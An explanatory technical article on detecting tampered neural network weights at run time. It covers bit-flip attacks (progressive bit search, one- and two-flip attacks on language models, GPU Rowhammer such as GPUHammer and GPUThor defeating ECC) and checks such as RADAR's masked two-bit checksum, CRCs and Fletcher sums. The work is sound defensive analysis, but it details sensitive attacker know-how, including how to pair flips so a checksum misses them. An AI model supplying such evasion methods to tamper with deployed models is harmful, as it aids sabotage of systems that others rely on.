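# Checksums, hashes and signatures for detecting tampered neural network weights at run time

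## What does a runtime check of neural network weights do, and what is it up against?

A neural network turns an input into an output through many multiplications and additions, and the numbers it multiplies by are its weights. Training sets the weights, which normally stay fixed afterward. The developer saves them to a file, a server loads the file into memory, and every request then uses the same millions or billions of numbers, so anyone who changes those numbers changes the model.

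A runtime check of the weights is a small extra computation that detects such changes while the model is in use. It computes a short value from the weights in memory and compares it with a value computed earlier from a clean copy. A mismatch means that something has altered the weights in between. Software distributors have published hashes for decades so that users can check downloaded files, but a runtime check covers the copy in memory, which can be damaged even when the file on disk is intact. A server may read the file once and then work from memory for weeks, so verifying the file only at start-up would miss any changes to the weights in memory during that time.

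Most of this literature is about the bit-flip attack, in which an attacker deliberately changes single stored bits in the weights to ruin the model or steer it. The attack works even on a model with ten million parameters because some bits affect its behavior far more than others.

### Why one flip can outweigh thousands

Engineers often round a trained model's weights to 8-bit integers, because small integers take less memory and multiply faster. A scale factor converts the integers back to real values. Nearly all hardware writes such integers in two's complement, where the eight bits b7 to b0 stand for

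value = −128·b7 + 64·b6 + 32·b5 + 16·b4 + 8·b3 + 4·b2 + 2·b1 + b0

so the value runs from −128 to 127. Flipping b0 moves a weight by 1. Flipping b7, the sign bit or most significant bit, moves it by 128, half the whole range. Take a weight of 5, or 00000101. With b0 flipped it becomes 4, and nobody will notice. With b7 flipped it becomes 10000101, which is −123. A weight of −3 (11111101) becomes 125 in the same way.

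Most weights in a trained network are close to zero, so a weight that jumps to 125 becomes one of the largest in its layer, and its contribution far outweighs those of its neighbours.

The effect of a bit flip depends on the weight as well as the bit's position within the byte, and most weights matter very little. Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), who propose a weight check in *RADAR*, cite an earlier finding that flipping 100 random bits lowered a network's accuracy by less than 1%. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2026) flipped random sign bits in 48 image classifiers, and even 100,000 flips did not reliably lower accuracy. An attacker therefore has to find the right bit in the right weight, which turns out to be easy.

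### What ten flips do to an image classifier

In 2019, Rakin, He and Fan published progressive bit search, the standard method for finding which bits to flip. The attacker needs a copy of the model and a small batch of data resembling its training data to compute gradients, which measure how fast the model's error rises as each bit changes. In every layer, the method flips the most promising bit, records how much the error grew, and flips the bit back. It then keeps the one flip across all layers that raised the error most, and repeats the search.

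Li and colleagues ran this search 100 times, with ten flips per run, against two 8-bit image classifiers. ResNet-20 sorts tiny pictures into ten categories (CIFAR-10), and the larger ResNet-18 sorts photographs into 1,000 (ImageNet).

| | ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the attack | 90.15% | 69.79% |
| Accuracy after 5 flips | 40.72% | 5.66% |
| Accuracy after 10 flips | 18.01% | 0.18% |
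| Sign-bit flips from 1 to 0, of 1,000 | 666 | 897 |
| Sign-bit flips from 0 to 1, of 1,000 | 334 | 16 |
| Flips of other bits, of 1,000 | 0 | 87 |
| Flips on weights between −32 and 32 | 844 of 1,000 | 936 of 979 tabulated |

Random guessing on ImageNet scores 0.1%. A ResNet-18 at 0.18% has lost practically everything it learned, through ten bits out of some ninety million.

The search usually picks a weight's sign bit. Li and colleagues write that it always does, but in their own counts for ResNet-18, 87 of 1,000 flips hit another bit, so a check that covered only sign bits would miss about one flip in eleven. Most of the targeted weights are small, and in ResNet-18 most are small and negative, so the flip raises them to between 96 and 127. The targets are also scattered through the model. When Li and colleagues divided the layers into small groups of weights, few groups held more than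 one of the ten targeted bits.

RADAR's check and its claims of low overhead both depend on this profile, which describes only one attack. An attacker who expects the sign bits to be guarded can flip b6 instead. In the same experiments, about 30 flips of b6 did roughly as much damage to ResNet-20 as ten sign-bit flips, which is more work for the attacker but hardly a prohibitive amount.

### One or two flips in a language model

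Language models often keep their weights in 16-bit floating-point formats such as BF16, where bit flips have different effects than in 8-bit integers. A floating-point number has a sign bit, exponent bits that set its scale, and fraction bits. Flipping the sign bit turns w into −w, which changes the weight by twice its magnitude. This barely changes a tiny weight, whereas the same flip changes any 8-bit integer weight by 128 steps. The dangerous sign flips in a floating-point model are therefore those on large weights.

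Galil and colleagues built an attack that, in its simplest form, flips the signs of the largest weights in a model's early layers. This form needs no data or gradients and never runs the model. Two such flips took Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model from Alibaba, from 78% to 0% on 50 problems from the MATH-500 mathematics test. Fifty problems is a small sample, but it is enough to show a drop this large. After the flips, the model repeated "I'm going to help you with the solution" over and over. It failed even though it is a mixture of experts, meaning that it sends each piece of text through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. The two flipped weights belonged to different experts. By contrast, the same model still scored 70% after 27 random sign flips in its first five blocks.

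Smaller models took slightly more flips to disable. With a stronger variant of the attack that makes one pass over random input, Galil and colleagues needed four flips to cut Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 95% and 17 to reduce that of NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 8B to zero. Flipping exponent bits does even more damage. One well-chosen exponent flip reduced all three models' accuracy to 0%, and a single *random* one reduced Qwen3-30B-A3B's to 6%. The finding that random flips are harmless holds for sign bits in image classifiers but not for exponent bits.

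Flipping the top exponent bit of 0.5 in the FP16 format produces 32,768, a value that a simple range test would catch and that may crash the program. The search in *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) avoids such conspicuous values by accepting a flip only if the changed weight stays between the smallest and largest weights already in its layer. It ranks the weights that still have an allowed flip by gradient times the largest allowed change, and skips whole stretches of the model that cannot contain a top-ranked weight. For the 14.8 billion weights of Qwen3-14B, it had to score only 15,569 candidates, and a search takes tens of minutes.

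The attack experiments covered seven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. In BF16, flipping one bit cut every model's score to zero on both a multiple-choice knowledge test (MMLU, where guessing scores 25%) and a sentiment test (SST-2, where guessing scores 50%). Zero is well below chance, so the models had probably stopped giving answers in a usable form. According to the abstract, a single flip also makes models with 8-bit weights collapse, but the detailed results are weaker. When the attack could change only the integer weights, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 cases, and the other three took three, five and seven flips. A model can also have many vulnerable bits. In the BF16 version of Qwen3-1.7B, flipping any one of 53 bits pushed the model below chance on MMLU.

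Users would complain about sabotage this blunt within minutes, but other attacks are harder to notice. Galil and colleagues point to TFL, a 2026 attack that steers chosen prompts toward outputs the attacker wants while mostly preserving the model's behaviour on everything else. A model altered this way could easily pass periodic accuracy tests and a test for weights of unusual size. Comparing the stored bits with their correct values can detect tampering that causes no obvious symptoms.

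### Flipping bits that belong to someone else

All of the language-model results above assume that the attacker can flip bits in memory. The best-studied way to do so is Rowhammer. DRAM, the main memory of computers and graphics cards, stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in tightly packed rows. When a program repeatedly opens one row, charge leaks from the rows beside it. If a cell loses enough charge before its next refresh, its bit flips. The attacker never writes to the victim's row, so ordinary memory permissions do not stop the attack.

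Rowhammer was a problem of processor memory for about a decade. In 2025, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar's *GPUHammer* showed that it also affects the memory of graphics cards (GPUs), where most large models run. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia warns users some GPUs could be at risk of damaging cyberattack*, a single GPUHammer bit flip cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 1%. The attack caused about 16 flips per gigabyte on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, which is few by the standards of processor memory. NVIDIA recommended turning on error-correcting code (ECC) memory. In a July 2025 notice, quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), it pointed out that the researchers had found that ECC "mitigates the Rowhammer problem".

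That was fair for about a year. In August 2026, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reported 72,000 to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, with ECC off. Memory chips detect rows that a program opens unusually often and refresh the neighbouring rows early. Attackers overwhelm this defence with decoy rows. Earlier GPU attacks opened each decoy as often as the row that caused the flips. GPUThor opens the damaging rows up to 6.6 times as often as those attacks did, and times its pattern to the moments when the defence is inactive.

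The headline figure of 500 to 23,500 times more flips than earlier GPU attacks somewhat overstates GPUThor's advantage, because it compares results on the A5000, the most vulnerable card, with earlier papers' results on the A6000. When Lin and colleagues ran GPUHammer's patterns on the same four cards, GPUThor still produced between 143 times (A5000) and 2,602 times (A6000) as many flips. Roughly one memory bit in 20,000 on the A5000 can now flip, whereas GPUHammer's published rate works out at one in 500 million, so an attacker has a far better chance of getting a particular weight bit to land on a weak cell.

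ECC memory stores extra check bits beside the data. NVIDIA does not publish its error-correcting code, but Lin and colleagues inferred that one check byte covers 16 bytes of data, or sixteen 8-bit weights. The hardware corrects one wrong bit in those 16 bytes and detects two. Three wrong bits can produce the same check result as one. The hardware then flips a fourth, correct bit and logs a corrected error, and the program continues with four wrong bits in its data.

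With ECC switched on, Lin and colleagues hammered four banks of an A6000 for about a day each. They got 94 double errors, each of which forces a reset of the card, and one silent triple error. They used both kinds to gain root, which is full control of the host computer. The double errors were usable because the card lets running programs continue for about 10 milliseconds before it kills them. That route also required switching off the host's IOMMU, the unit that restricts which parts of main memory a device can reach. The A6000 is the only card on which anyone has shown ECC failing. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* incorrectly credits the attack with root access on all four cards with ECC enabled, but the other three were in cloud machines whose provider did not offer the ECC setting. The researchers expect the A5000 to fare worse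 than the A6000 because it had 306 double and two triple flips with ECC off. They saw no flips on the other cards they tried, including an A30 with HBM2 memory, a 4090 and the newer L4 and L40. Those cards may be immune, or they may need a different hammering pattern.

NVIDIA has since changed its advice, and ECC alone no longer counts as a complete fix. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing for research, summarises the new security notice as advising users to keep ECC on, turn on IOMMU isolation, prefer data-centre products where assurance matters, monitor error counters and unexpected resets, and review who shares a GPU with whom.

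ECC is still well worth having to protect weights. On the A6000, it turned nearly every multi-bit error into a crash, which is disruptive but hard to miss. In rare cases, an error can still go undetected. GPUThor targeted the tables that map memory addresses, not model weights, but GPUHammer had already shown that bits in weights can be flipped too. If a flip in a weight gets past ECC, it raises no alarm unless something else compares the weights with a record of their original values.

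### The four steps of a check

Nearly every scheme for doing that follows the same outline.

1. Compute a reference value from weights known to be clean, usually just before deployment. Many papers call it the golden signature.
2. Put the reference value in trusted storage, which is memory the attacker is assumed to be unable to change, such as memory on the processor chip itself.
3. While the model runs, compute the value again from the weights now in main memory.
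4. Compare the two values, and raise an alarm if they differ.

A full second copy of the weights in trusted storage would reveal any change, but on-chip memory is far too small to hold one, so runtime checks store a short summary instead. RADAR, for example, divides each layer of ResNet-18 into groups of 512 weights and keeps a two-bit checksum for each group, which comes to 5.6 kilobytes for a model of more than eleven megabytes. The check happens as the processor fetches weights from main memory into its cache, just before it uses them.

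A k-bit check value can take only 2^k forms, so many different sets of weights must share the same value, and some tampered sets will share it with the originals. The chance that tampered weights have the same check value as the originals is called the miss probability. It depends on the kind of check value and on whether the attacker is trying to match it.

The outline also assumes that the weights are intact when the reference value is computed. If someone has already altered them, later checks will accept the altered weights. But the check does not depend on how the bits changed. Galil and colleagues list several ways to change them besides Rowhammer, including malicious software with system privileges, compromised firmware, and plugged-in devices that write directly to memory.

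### Checksum, hash, MAC, signature

Papers on weight checking use "checksum", "hash" and "signature" loosely. RADAR, for example, calls its two-bit checksums "signatures", although it doesn't sign them. The differences matter because each kind of value is safe only against an attacker with particular limits.

| Kind of value | How it works | What it assumes about the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum | Simple arithmetic on the data, such as a sum. No key. | Does not tailor the changes to keep the checksum the same, and cannot alter the reference value. |
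| Cryptographic hash | Thorough mixing of the data into a short digest, so that finding other data with the same digest is infeasible. No key. | May know everything and choose any change, but cannot alter the reference digest. |
| Message authentication code (MAC) | A digest that depends on a secret key. Whoever verifies it needs the same key. | May read and overwrite both the data and the stored code, but cannot learn the key. |
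| Digital signature | A value made with a private key, which anyone can verify with the matching public key. | May read everything on the verifying machine, but does not hold the private key and cannot swap the public key for another. |

If the check is a sum of the weights, adding 1 to one weight and subtracting 1 from another leaves it unchanged. Random faults seldom cancel out like this, but an attacker who knows about the sum can choose changes that do. A cryptographic hash detects such changes, but its reference digest must be protected, because an attacker who can replace the digest can compute a new one for the tampered weights. MACs and digital signatures require a protected key instead of a protected digest, so the check value itself can be stored in ordinary memory.

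### The attacker these checks have in mind

The usual attacker knows the model's weights and the checking algorithm, can flip some bits in main memory, and can neither read nor write trusted storage. Li and colleagues, who give more detail than most, assume the attacker has the architecture, the parameters and a small dataset similar to the training data, and knows that a checksum guards the weights. The attacker does not know the secret key that RADAR mixes into its sums, or how RADAR assigns weights to groups. They also assume the attacker does not control the operating system's kernel, because an attacker who did could break the system anyway.

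Assuming that an attacker knows all the weights once seemed generous, but anyone can download the weights of the Qwen, Llama and Gemma models in the experiments above. The attack by Galil and colleagues needs even less, only write access to the weights and no data.

Li and colleagues also assume that every flip takes time and effort, and that the attacker will therefore stop once accuracy has collapsed. Both assumptions have held up poorly. GPUThor produced 3,584 flips an hour on the A5000, about one a second, compared with 20 an hour for the best earlier GPU attack. Flips occur only in weak memory cells, so not all of them are useful to an attacker. But an attacker with so many to choose from might use a few extra to make a checksum match, so a check that is safe only because flips are scarce is somewhat doubtful on such a card.

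The assumption about the kernel is the more serious one. GPUThor gives an attacker root on the host, which is enough to switch off a check that runs as ordinary software or overwrite a reference value in main memory. The standard threat model still assumes an attacker who shares the GPU and damages weights but gains no further access. To withstand an attacker who controls the whole machine, a check must store its reference value and run its comparison somewhere the operating system cannot reach.

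## How can a two-bit checksum reveal a flipped weight?

The runtime checks with the lowest overhead add up a group of weights and keep a few bits of the total. RADAR can check 512 weights with two bits because flipping the sign bit of an 8-bit weight changes it by 128, whatever its original value. Li and colleagues also mix a secret key into the sum and build each group from weights that lie far apart in memory. The basic arithmetic works without these steps, which the next section adds.

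### Two bits of a sum

Call the sum of the G weights in a group M. The two check bits are

S_A = floor(M/256) mod 2

S_B = floor(M/128) mod 2

where "floor" rounds down to a whole number and "mod 2" gives 0 for an even number and 1 for an odd one. Written in binary, M has one bit worth 128 and another worth 256. Those bits are S_B and S_A, so the hardware can read them off without dividing anything.

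The pair (S_A, S_B) cycles as M grows. It is 0,0 while M is between 0 and 127, then 0,1 up to 255, 1,0 up to 383 and 1,1 up to 511, and it returns to 0,0 at 512. A sign-bit flip changes M by exactly 128, which moves it to the next range up or down, so S_B always changes.

With several sign-bit flips in one group, only the net movement counts:

- Two flips in the same direction move M by 256. S_B returns to its old value, but S_A changes, so the check still catches them.
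- Two flips in opposite directions cancel, M stays the same, and the check misses them.
- Three flips in the same direction move M by 384, which changes S_B.
- Four flips in the same direction move M by 512, a full cycle, and the check misses them.

The check misses a set of sign-bit flips when the number of upward flips minus the number of downward flips is a multiple of four, including zero.

S_A therefore helps more when an attack tends to push weights the same way. In ResNet-18, nearly all of the sign-bit flips went from 1 to 0, which adds 128 to the weight. If the directions of two flips in a group are independent, only about 3% of pairs would cancel. In ResNet-20, the flips split two to one between the two directions, so about 44% of pairs would cancel and S_A would detect only a little over half.

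### Four weights, worked through

For example, a group containing the weights 12, −7, 30 and 5 has a sum of 40, so both check bits are 0. The table shows how several changes affect the sum. Its S_C column is a third check bit, explained below.

| Change | Weights afterwards | M | S_A, S_B | Two-bit check | S_C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12, −7, 30, 5 | 40 | 0, 0 | | 0 |
| Sign bit of 12 | −116, −7, 30, 5 | −88 | 1, 1 | detected | 0 |
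| Sign bits of 12 and 30 | −116, −7, −98, 5 | −216 | 1, 0 | detected | 0 |
| Sign bits of 12 and −7 | −116, 121, 30, 5 | 40 | 0, 0 | missed | 0 |
| Second-highest bit of 12 | 76, −7, 30, 5 | 104 | 0, 0 | missed | 1 |
| Second-highest bit of −7 | 12, −71, 30, 5 | −24 | 1, 1 | detected | 1 |

For the negative sums, remember that floor rounds down: −88/128 becomes −1, which is odd.

An attacker can hide a sign-bit flip by also flipping the sign bit of a weight with the opposite sign in the same group, and nearly every group has such a weight. In the example, the weights 12 and −7 become −116 and 121. This is about as much damage as two flips can do to them, but the check bits still match.

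### The lower bits, and a third check bit

Flipping b6, the second-highest bit, moves M by 64, or half a band. M leaves its band only if it started in the half nearer the edge it moves towards. Half of all values of M meet this condition, so the check detects about half of these flips. In the example, it misses the flip in 12 but detects the one in −7. Since b6 is 0 in 12 and 1 in −7, the two flips move the sum in opposite directions.

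The chance of detecting a flip halves with each less significant bit. If M is equally likely to fall anywhere in its band, the check catches 1/4 of b5 flips, 1/8 of b4 flips and 1/128 of b0 flips.

A third stored bit closes the gap at b6:

S_C = floor(M/64) mod 2

A single b6 flip always changes S_C, and the chance of detecting a b5 flip rises to one half. The extra bit doesn't help detect sign-bit flips, which change M by multiples of 128, so opposite pairs and groups of four still escape. An attacker can also mix positions, since one sign-bit flip that adds 128 and two b6 flips that each subtract 64 leave M unchanged.

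Li and colleagues left the third bit, S_C, out of their main design because an attack on b6 needs more flips, but they added it when discussing an attacker who knows about the checksum. Including it looks like the better choice, since it increases a very small amount of storage by only half.

Checks that keep only a remainder can miss every flip at a particular bit position. *SANAI* (2026) describes two hardware checkers for 8-bit weights. One computes a weighted sum of each block and tests where it falls on a repeating scale. It catches every b6 flip and half of b5 flips but no sign-bit flips, because a sign-bit flip moves the sum by exactly two periods of the scale. *SANAI* favours an error-detecting code computed on blocks of sixteen weights, which catches a single flip at any bit position, including the sign bit.

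### What longer checks guarantee

Engineers faced the same choices long before anyone attacked neural networks, mostly in the small networks that link controllers in cars and aircraft. They compare checks by Hamming distance, the smallest number of flipped bits that can leave the data and its check value in agreement. A check with Hamming distance 3 catches every one-bit and two-bit error but misses at least one three-bit error. Koopman, Driscoll and Hall (2015) worked out these distances for the common checks in *Selection of Cyclic Redundancy Code and Checksum Algorithms*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration.

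The weakest checksum is a single parity bit, which records whether the number of 1s is odd or even. It catches any odd number of flips but misses every even number. An addition checksum adds up blocks of data, usually bytes, and keeps the low bits of the total. An 8-bit sum catches any single flip, because flipping bit p always changes bit p of the sum, but it misses some pairs of flips.

The same reasoning that explains RADAR's blind spots gives the share of flip pairs that the addition checksum misses. Two random flips land in the same bit position one time in eight. In the lower seven positions, they cancel if one bit changes from 0 to 1 and the other from 1 to 0, which happens half the time in random data. In the top position, the checksum always misses them because the adder discards the carry from its highest bit. The checksum therefore misses 1/8 × (7/8 × 1/2 + 1/8), or 7.0%, of pairs.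 Koopman and colleagues found a rate of 6.99% in simulations on 1,024-bit blocks of random data. One's complement addition, which adds the discarded carry back in at the lowest bit, lowers the rate to 6.2%.

S_A is the bit just above the eight that an ordinary byte checksum keeps. RADAR stores this bit but omits seven of those eight, which is sensible if the attacker targets only sign bits.

Two other families of checksum can catch more errors. A Fletcher checksum keeps a second running total and adds the first total to it after every block, so the result also depends on each block's position. It can catch every pair of bit flips in data up to a certain length. The cyclic redundancy check (CRC) treats the data as one long polynomial with coefficients 0 and 1, divides it by a fixed polynomial and keeps the remainder. Its Hamming distance depends on the polynomial and on the length of the data.

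| Check on a group of 8-bit weights | Bits kept | What it always catches | What can escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1 | Any odd number of flips | Every even number |
| RADAR's S_A and S_B | 2 | Any odd number of sign-bit flips, if no other bits change | Half of single b6 flips; opposite pairs of sign bits |
| Byte sum | 8 | Any one flip | 7% of random pairs |
| Fletcher-16 | 16 | Any two flips, up to 254 weights | Some triples |
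| CRC-13 | 13 | Any two flips, at 512 weights | Some triples |
| A well-chosen CRC-16 | 16 | Any three flips, up to 4,093 weights | Some sets of four |

The CRC-13 row comes from Li and colleagues, who considered CRCs for RADAR and rejected them because their overhead was too high. The CRC needs 13 bits because a k-bit CRC can reach Hamming distance 3 only up to 2^k − 1 − k bits of data. For 12 bits the limit is 4,083, just short of the 4,096 bits in a group of 512 weights. Covering only the sign bits would take a 10-bit CRC. One compromise is the single-sum method proposed in Koopman (2023), *An Improved Modular Addition Checksum Algorithm*, which reaches Hamming distance 3, or 4 with an added parity bit, using ordinary integer division.

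These tables assume random noise, but the Hamming distances also hold against an attacker because they are worst-case figures. If a CRC catches every set of three flips in a group, it catches any three that an attacker picks. The percentages apply only to random flips, since an attacker will choose from the 7% of pairs that cancel. With four or more flips available, an attacker can also work out a pattern that the CRC misses. Koopman (2023), in *Large-Block Modular Addition Checksum Algorithms*, calls checksums inherently insecure and meant only for non-malicious corruption.

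If an attacker overwrites a whole group with unrelated numbers, the type of check hardly matters, and a k-bit value matches by chance about once in 2^k times. RADAR's two-bit checksum would miss about one such group in four, but the chance that it misses every overwritten group shrinks quickly as more groups are overwritten.

### Which bits matter in a floating-point weight?

RADAR was built for 8-bit integers, in which each bit is worth twice the one below it. Floating-point weights have no such order. BF16 has one sign bit s, eight exponent bits e and seven fraction bits m, and stands for

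value = (−1)^s × 2^(e−127) × 1.m

*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) describes what a single bit flip does to a BF16 value. Flipping one fraction bit changes the value by at most half its size, less than a sign flip does. Flipping exponent bit p, counting from 0 at the bottom, multiplies or divides the value by 2^(2^p). For the top exponent bit, the factor is 2^128, about 3 × 10^38, so a flip turns 0.5 into 1.7 × 10^38.

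Direction matters a great deal here. A 0 that becomes 1 in the exponent makes the weight bigger, with hardly any limit. A 1 that becomes 0 shrinks it towards zero, so the change is never larger than the weight itself. Consider a weight of about 0.01, whose exponent field is 120, or 01111000:

- Flipping the top exponent bit gives about 3 × 10^36.
- Flipping any of the next four bits, which are all 1s, brings the weight close to zero.
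- Flipping the last three bits, which are 0s, gives 0.16, 0.04 and 0.02 in turn.
- Flipping the sign gives −0.01.

Flipping the sign bit causes the fourth-largest change, although it is the highest bit in storage. In *Functional Error Correction for Robust Neural Networks* (2020), a method that chose which bits of 32-bit floating-point weights to protect passed over some of the higher exponent bits in favour of lower ones. The same arithmetic probably explains this result, because that format has the same eight-bit exponent as BF16.

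Fault experiments suggest that flipping the top exponent bit does the most damage. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) injected single-bit faults into FP16 calculations while language models were reading a prompt. On a yes/no question test, the model Phi scored 62.79% when the top exponent bit flipped and between 80.46% and 92.89% when other bits flipped. Those faults were temporary, whereas a flipped weight stays wrong for every request. In *The Weight of a Bit* (2026), electromagnetic pulses aimed at a chip pushed 32-bit floating-point weights from between −1 and 1 to beyond 10^30, while integer formats held up better.

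A check that guards only the top exponent bit can miss the one-bit attack by Guo and colleagues, which keeps weights within their layer's normal range. For example, if a layer's weights run from −1 to 1, the largest change the attack can make to a weight of 0.5 is to flip its sign, giving −0.5. Converting the model to 8-bit integers does not remove the problem. The software that Guo and colleagues used leaves small tensors, such as biases and normalisation weights, in floating point. When the attack could also change those tensors, one flip was enough in every model they tried. A checksum that covers only the integer weights leaves these tensors unprotected.

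### Adding up the bits instead of the values

Extending the checksum by adding up the floating-point values works badly because floating-point addition rounds. Two correct computations of the same total can differ slightly if they add in a different order, so the check needs a tolerance. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, measured detection rates for a related check with a tolerance, which verifies matrix multiplications by computing the same row sums in two ways and comparing them. With the threshold set for about one false alarm per million BF16 multiplications, the check caught 304 of 400 single exponent flips, or 76%. It caught none of 600 samples with flips in the lowest three fraction bits. These rates don't transfer directly to stored weights because the flips were in the product of the multiplication.

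Khosla also found a bug that anyone writing such a check could repeat. Some exponent flips produced results that were infinite or not a number. The program's comparison with the threshold was false for these results, so the most extreme errors passed the check.

A check on stored weights only has to read them, so it can treat each 16-bit pattern as an integer and add the integers. Integer addition is exact, so the check can compare totals without allowing for rounding error. As with the byte sum, a single flip of bit p always changes bit p of the total.

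RADAR's choice of two bits would carry over poorly to BF16. The equivalent there keeps the bits of M worth 2^15 and 2^16. It would catch any single sign flip, but only half of the flips in the top exponent bit and one in 64 of the flips that turn 0.01 into 0.16. Catching any single flip in the sign or exponent takes nine bits of the sum, or six in FP16. It then makes sense to keep all sixteen bits and catch any single flip anywhere.

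Two or three bit flips can still cancel out. Turning on the top exponent bit of one small weight adds 2^14 to the integer sum. The next exponent bit is worth 2^13 and is 1 in practically every weight smaller than 2, so turning it off in two other weights of the group subtracts the same amount. Those two weights fall to nearly zero, which will hardly affect the model, but the first becomes enormous. The full 16-bit sum is unchanged. The attacker only needs to know which weights share a group.

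## What do secret masks and interleaving add?

The two-bit checksum misses two sign-bit flips that change a group's sum in opposite directions. Anyone who knows which weights share a group can arrange such a pair. RADAR therefore uses a secret key to decide which weights to negate before adding them up, and a secret interleaving rule to decide which weights form a group.

### Hiding the signs

Each layer has its own random 16-bit key. When the check sums a group, it uses one key bit per weight, adding the weight if the bit is 1 and subtracting it if the bit is 0. It then keeps the same two bits of the total M as before.

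If the key negates only the second weight in the earlier group of 12, −7, 30 and 5, the masked sum is 12 + 7 + 30 + 5 = 54 and both check bits are 0. An attacker then flips the sign bits of 12 and −7, the pair that the unmasked check missed, which turns them into −116 and 121. The masked sum is now −116 − 121 + 30 + 5 = −202, so S_A becomes 1 and the check raises an alarm.

Had the key negated both weights or neither, the same pair would have escaped. What happens to a pair of sign-bit flips depends on their directions and on two key bits:

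| | Same key bit for both weights | Different key bits |
|---|---|---|
| Flips in opposite directions | M unchanged, missed | M moves by 256, detected |
| Flips in the same direction | M moves by 256, detected | M unchanged, missed |

A secret mask leaves as many flip patterns undetected as before, but the attacker no longer knows which ones. With random key bits, any even number of sign-bit flips in a group escapes detection exactly half the time, while the check still catches every odd number.

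The mask makes detection worse against an attacker who ignores the checksum, because it raises the share of pairs in ResNet-18 that cancel from about 3% to half. But it also prevents an attacker from relying on pairs deliberately built to cancel. If ten such pairs each sit in a separate group, the chance that all ten go unnoticed is one in 1,024.

The mask also hides M, which matters for flips of b6, the second-highest bit, that go undetected only if M stays inside its band. Without a mask, an attacker who knows the weights in a group can compute M and choose only flips that keep it inside the band. With the mask, the attacker knows neither M nor the direction in which a flip will move it, so each flip has an even chance of being detected.

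### Building groups from distant weights

Interleaving lowers the number of pairs that fall in the same group. The 512 weights in a group are spaced a fixed distance apart instead of being neighbours. With a distance of 8, for example, the first group holds the weights at positions 0, 8, 16 and so on. In all their experiments, Li and colleagues set the distance equal to the group size G, plus an offset of 3.

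If F flips fall uniformly across the weights, each of the F(F−1)/2 pairs of flips has a probability of about one over the number of groups of sharing a group by chance. ResNet-18 has about 11.7 million weights, or some 22,900 groups of 512. Ten flips form 45 pairs, so the expected number of shared pairs is 45/22,900, or about 0.002. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of flips, so 100 flips would give about 0.2 shared pairs per attack.

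The estimate also predicts how many flips the check should miss. A shared pair escapes half the time and takes two flips with it, so the expected number of missed sign-bit flips is about equal to the expected number of shared pairs. Real attacks miss that prediction by a wide margin:

| Model and grouping | Groups | Missed flips expected, of 10 | Missed flips measured, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, G = 8, interleaved | about 34,000 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
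| ResNet-20, G = 64, neighbouring weights | about 4,200 | 0.01 | about 3 |
| ResNet-18, G = 512, interleaved | about 22,900 | 0.002 | about 0.4 |

The measured values come from Li and colleagues, except the 97.5% detection rate for ResNet-20 at G = 8. That rate comes from *HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021), which lists it for RADAR in a comparison with its own check.

### Why flips cluster

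Progressive bit search spreads its flips unevenly across layers. Each step targets the layer where a flip does the most damage, and a layer chosen at one step has a good chance of being chosen again at the next. Javaheripi and Koushanfar ran the attack 50 times on ResNet-20 and found that most flips fell in two of its 20 layers. In the networks they profiled, the most heavily hit layer received at most about five flips per attack on average.

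*DeepHammer* (2020), which carried out such attacks on real memory chips, reports that the targeted bits are mostly in the first and last few layers. It attributes this to early errors growing as they pass through the network and late errors altering the output directly. Attacks on language models can be just as concentrated. *SilentStriker* (2025) searches one module at a time. If the model uses 8-bit integers, it flips the sign bits of the weights with the largest gradients in each module. It then selects the module where the flips do the most damage.

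The estimate should therefore use the layer's size, not the model's. ResNet-18's first layer has 9,408 weights, which make only 19 groups of 512, so two flips in that layer have about a 1 in 18 chance of sharing a group.

Even that is too optimistic when groups are runs of neighbouring weights. A layer near the input of ResNet-20 has 2,304 weights, or 36 groups of 64. Five flips there form ten pairs, and if the flips land at random within the layer, an average of 0.28 pairs share a group. The check missed about three flips in ten, so the flips must also crowd together inside layers. *SANAI* shows this crowding directly. A 500-flip attack put up to 14 faults among 24 adjacent weights, but no more than three in any group after a secret random shuffle. Some defences rely on the crowding. For example, *Concurrent weight encoding-based detection for bit-flip attack on neural network accelerators*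 (2020) uses the "spatial locality" of the flips to tell an attack from random faults.

These results all come from simulated attacks, which can flip any bit. Rowhammer is more restrictive. DeepHammer's search flips at most one bit in each 4-kilobyte page of memory, and *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) found much the same limit in practice. It re-examined an earlier attack that needed 210 flips in a single page of a ResNet-32, and only one of them was achievable.

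A page holds eight runs of 512 neighbouring 8-bit weights. If an attacker can flip only one bit per page, two flips can fall in the same run only if it straddles a page boundary. An interleaved group of 512 draws its weights from dozens of pages, so two flips can fall in the same group. Interleaving defends against flips clustered close together and against attackers who choose which flips to pair, but it may add no protection over contiguous groups against an ordinary Rowhammer attack.

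### What the detection experiments found

Li and colleagues ran 100 attacks of ten flips each and counted how many flips the two-bit check detected. On ResNet-18 with interleaving, it detected 9.6 out of 10 on average, and the average stayed at around 9.5 even with large groups. On ResNet-20 without interleaving, it detected nearly all ten when groups were small but only about seven when G = 64, and interleaving recovered much of that loss.

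Interleaving recovers less with small groups, probably because of the chosen distance. At G = 8 the distance is 8 or 11, depending on how one reads the offset, so a group spans fewer than 90 weights. A single filter in an early ResNet-20 layer, the set of weights behind one output channel, has 144, so flips concentrated in one filter can still fall in the same group. At G = 64 a group spans more than 4,000 weights, which covers many filters.

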